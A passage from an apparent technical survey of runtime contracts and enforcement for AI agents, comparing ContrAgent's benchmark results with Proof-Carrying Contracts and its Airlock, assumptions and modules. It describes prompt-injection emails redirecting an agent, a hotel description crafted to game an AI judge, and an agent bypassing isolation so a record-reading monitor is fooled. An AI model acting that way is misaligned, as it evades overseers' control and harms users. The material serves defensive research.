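| Trained attack detector | 7.95% | 41.9% | about 50 ms |
| Language model that removes unneeded tools | 6.84% | 71.8% | about 500 ms |
| ContrAgent | 11.1% | 71.8% | 0.16 ms |

Removing unneeded tools stopped more attacks than ContrAgent and completed the same share of tasks, but it took about 3,000 times as long per call. ContrAgent's contracts took the legitimate recipients partly from each task's reference solution, which a real deployment wouldn't have. A version that learned from the recorded attacks let only 0.79% succeed, but Xiao and colleagues tested it on those same attacks. Across the 22 models they examined, 82% of the missed attacks involved no malicious tool call. Some only changed what the agent told the user, which a contract on tool calls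 can't prevent.

The other two benchmarks use recorded sessions only. On R-Judge's 571 records, ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe ones, and 97% of its alarms were correct. Its combined score of 91.8% was well above GPT-4o's 74.4% and slightly above the human baseline of about 89%. AgentAuditor, a slower system that uses a language model as the judge, did better.

τ²-bench normally scores customer-service agents by the final state of a database. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 reached the right state in all four of four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. When ContrAgent also required compliance with the written policy, the figure fell to 0% in every domain. Most of that drop came from a single rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without this rule, the figures were 19% to 59%.

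These scores measure blocking and detection. They don't show how often the separate verdicts are right about which side was at fault, although those verdicts distinguish ContrAgent's contracts from ordinary rules.

### Approaches with a single verdict

Two earlier systems, FORGE and Agent-C, also check an agent's history against logical rules. According to Xiao and colleagues, neither separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees by the agent. FORGE returns only "permit" or "deny", so an operator who sees a denied refund has to work out separately whether the agent or the policy service was at fault.

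*Soteria* (2026) gives each tool a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its results, as Hoare did for programs, and adds rules about whole traces. A run conforms if it obeys the rules and every call meets its tool's precondition. The definition doesn't require tools to meet their postconditions, so a run can still conform when a payment tool sends the wrong amount, unless the mistake breaks one of the rules.

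*Agenra* (2026) uses a small program with properties proved in Lean to decide which tool calls may run. It lists what users still have to trust, including the behaviour of external tools. The program can check that a reviewer approved a call and that nobody has used the approval before, but not that the reviewer was right.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, a single list of mandatory gates covering both the agent and its surroundings. The agent may act only if every gate passes, and an unknown result counts as a failure. For example, before an agent places a medication order, the medication list must be current and a qualified clinician must have time to review the order. If no clinician can respond by the deadline, the order waits or the process stops. The contract therefore includes an explicit assumption about staff capacity, which many safety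 plans leave unstated.

The proposal is a policy schema, not a deployed enforcement engine, but Zabolotnii tested an implementation of three gates on constructed programming tasks. He compared the gates with a rule that refuses an action if its weighted risk score is 0.6 or more. With weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, a single definite violation never reaches 0.6, so the action is allowed. He proved that the rule and the gates agree on every case exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, provided the signals are yes/no and each occurs alone in some case.

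A language model from another vendor then wrote 124 new cases without seeing the gates' code. The gates let through 35 of the 79 cases they were meant to stop, and a well-tuned score let through the same 35. Even after Zabolotnii set aside cases outside the detectors' stated scope, 16 of 62 got through. Strict rules for combining checks don't help if none of them tests for the problem. In a separate simulated test, a conventional system with the same policy and memory made the same decision as the Runtime Assurance Contract on all 72 actions.

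### A proof for every call

ContrAgent's limit of $42 applies to the number that the agent writes in the call. If the payment service adds a $3 fee to a $41 refund, the agent has kept the contract even though the company pays $44. Proof-Carrying Contracts (Ciliberto and colleagues, October 2026) requires a mathematical model of what each tool can do. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which executes a call only if the agent supplies a formal proof that every outcome in the model satisfies the contract.

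In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees. It may send the family's passport only to the consulate and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 by an AI model that both sides have chosen. The Airlock holds the passport and a payment of €300. It releases the payment once the agent proves that the rooms are confirmed and the visa granted, and refunds the family if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

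The Airlock works out what the agent must prove. Let s be a record of the bookings, spending and disclosures so far, and let C(s) mean that this record satisfies the clauses. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that, according to the tool's model, a call with input i that starts from s can reach s′ at some moment. For every s that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see, the agent must prove two statements:

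- There is at least one s′ for which D(i, s, s′) holds.
- Every s′ for which D(i, s, s′) holds also satisfies C.

The first statement rules out a model that allows no outcome for a call, which would make the second statement vacuously true. Records can also change while the agent looks for a proof, so the proof must cover a stated number of the Airlock's own control steps in the meantime.

Suppose the agent has committed €900 for the first night. A second booking capped at €1,100 brings the total to at most €2,000, so the agent can prove that it stays within the budget. A booking capped at €1,200 could bring the total to €2,100, so no proof exists, even if the hotel would probably charge less. The agent doesn't have to prove its whole plan in advance, and it can change the plan after each result.

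In the paper's sample session, an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unknown address. The agent tries, but it can't prove that this recipient is permitted, so the call never runs, whether or not the Airlock identifies the email as an attack.

### The seven assumptions

The guarantee rests on seven assumptions, A1 to A7.

| Assumption | What has to be true | How it could fail for the trip |
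|---|---|---|
| A1, sound checking | The proof checker accepts only true statements | A bug lets a false proof through |
| A2, coverage | Each tool's model includes every record that a call can really produce | The booking tool also sends passport data to the hotel, but its model leaves this out |
| A3, start and control | The Airlock's own control routine starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it compliant between calls | The routine waits too long, and the deadline passes with the contract still open |
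| A4, execution | The Airlock runs as specified, and the call that runs is the one whose proof it checked | Someone changes the recipient after the check |
| A5, fidelity | The records keep describing the world correctly | The hotel charges more than the cap, so the family has spent more than the record shows |
| A6, adequacy | If the records comply with the clauses, the world is safe | The family wants the whole trip to cost at most €2,000, but the clause counts only hotels |
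| A7, isolation | The agent affects the world only through calls that the Airlock has checked | The agent has its own internet connection and emails the hotel directly |

A5 and A6 connect records to the world, much as Jackson and Zave's domain knowledge W connects a specification S to a requirement R. How strong they need to be depends on what a record means. If it means "the room is reserved", it becomes false when the hotel cancels, even though nobody has changed the record, so an engineer who chooses this meaning has to assume that the hotel keeps its reservations. A record that means "the hotel confirmed this room on 3 May" stays true after a cancellation and doesn't need that assumption.

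Once the meanings are fixed, arithmetic can establish part of A6. Suppose the agent uses two payment providers, and the recorded commitments b₁ and b₂ are upper limits on the actual charges a₁ and a₂. If the clause requires b₁ + b₂ ≤ 2,000, then a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2,000. The family still has to decide whether a spending limit is the protection it wants.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 5 of the paper combines the assumptions. A1, A3, A4, A6 and A7 must hold as stated, while A2 and A5 need to hold only for runs of the tools in which none of the agent's own programs is active. The following is then true for every agent, including a malicious one, and for any requests and proofs it submits:

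1. The world stays safe, in the sense the parties have defined, from the moment the contract starts until it closes.
2. If the contract ends in settlement, the goal had been achieved in the world when settlement began.
3. If the Airlock terminates the contract, it has found one of the agreed reasons for doing so.
4. If the contract starts and has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then.

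The last three points apply to contracts in the paper's standard form, including the travel contract. The theorem guarantees that a refund procedure begins by the deadline, but not that the bank completes the transfer.

Isolation lets the theorem cover every agent. If the agent had its own access to a mailbox, it could delete messages while a tool was reading them, and the tool's model would have to allow for everything the agent might do. Under A7, a tool's effects depend only on the state of the world, the tool and the input. Engineers can then assess each tool once, and the family can change agents without having the tools reassessed.

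Ciliberto and colleagues also wrote the definitions and proofs in Lean 4. The Lean files state the assumptions explicitly, so a reader can rely on Lean to check that the guarantees follow from them. Lean can't establish that a particular hotel respects the cap on a booking.

The paper reports no benchmark results and leaves open whether people can write such contracts and whether agents can find the proofs in time and at an acceptable cost. ContrAgent gives weaker guarantees about the effects of a call, but its tests give some idea of how it performs.

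### How modules pass on their conditions

Writing models for every hotel and bank from scratch would take a lot of work. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore package tools into modules, each with its models, its proofs and a list of the conditions the proofs depend on. They describe three types.

A payment module records each payment instruction in a register before sending it. If it waited for the provider's reply before recording the instruction, a charge could arrive that was not yet in the register. The proof that no instruction is missing from the register assumes that only this module can change the register or issue payments. The provider must therefore reject instructions from anyone else.

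A booking module records answers from a booking service. Proofs about the module depend on the service giving only answers that its specification allows, and on the module checking who sent each answer and recording it correctly. Checking the sender doesn't show that the answer is true.

A mailbox module describes a mailbox whose contents can change without any action by the agent. An empty mailbox shows that no message is waiting only if the mail service never deletes a message before the agent has processed it, so the module must include that assumption.

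To combine modules, an engineer must check that running one doesn't cause changes that another assumes won't happen, as in Jones's rely-guarantee method. For example, a merchant may charge for an earlier payment while the agent is booking a room, so the payment module's description of idle periods must allow for this. If the check succeeds, the proofs about A2 hold for the combined system, as do those about A5 once the contract has started. The conditions on the hotel, the provider and the mail service still apply. If the payment provider later changes its access rules, the list of conditions shows which contracts need another review.

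### Who answers for what remains

Before signing, the parties can decide what to do about each remaining condition. They can prove it from more specific conditions, make a named party responsible for it, reduce the risk through tests or monitoring, or accept the risk. For the trip, the result could include these entries.

| Remaining condition | Who could answer for it | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
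| The provider never charges more than an instruction allows | Payment provider | Tests, and comparison of instructions with statements |
| The hotel keeps a confirmed room | Hotel | Booking terms and past cancellations |
| The agent can't get around the Airlock | Operator of the Airlock | Security review and attempts to break out |
| The clauses protect what the family cares about | The family and the agency | Sample trips that satisfy every clause but would be useless |

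This resembles the safety manual for a chip, but the parties can also agree on remedies beforehand. If a statement shows an excessive charge, the family could get a refund under the contract from money set aside for that purpose. Money can't retrieve a passport that has reached the wrong person, so for that clause the family needs good evidence as well as someone to hold responsible.

### What replaces trust in the agent

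With Proof-Carrying Contracts, the family doesn't need to know whether the agency's agent is honest, competent or under an attacker's control, but it does need to know more about the hotel, the payment provider, the computer that runs the Airlock and what the records mean. This is often a good trade, because engineers can inspect software and access rights, companies can accept liability, and both kinds of evidence remain valid when the agency installs a new model.

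These assumptions don't mention the agent, but they have to hold for any input it chooses. A booking service that handled a million ordinary requests correctly may still fail on one that a capable agent designs to exploit a bug. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a hotel description written to win a high rating from the AI judge. If a contract lets the agent write freely to people, the models must also cover whatever a persuasive message could lead those people to do. Tests with cooperative agents are weak evidence in either case, for the same reason that randomly chosen routes were weak evidence about the route an optimizer would pick.

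These guarantees also depend on the agent having no other way to act. ContrAgent assumes that the surrounding software reports every event faithfully, and Li and colleagues assume that all relevant device commands pass through their checks. OpenAI's incident report of August 2026 describes an isolation assumption that failed in July 2026. If A7 fails for the travel contract, the agent could book a €3,000 hotel over its own connection. The Airlock's records would still show €900, so a monitor that reads only those records would report that the contract was being kept.
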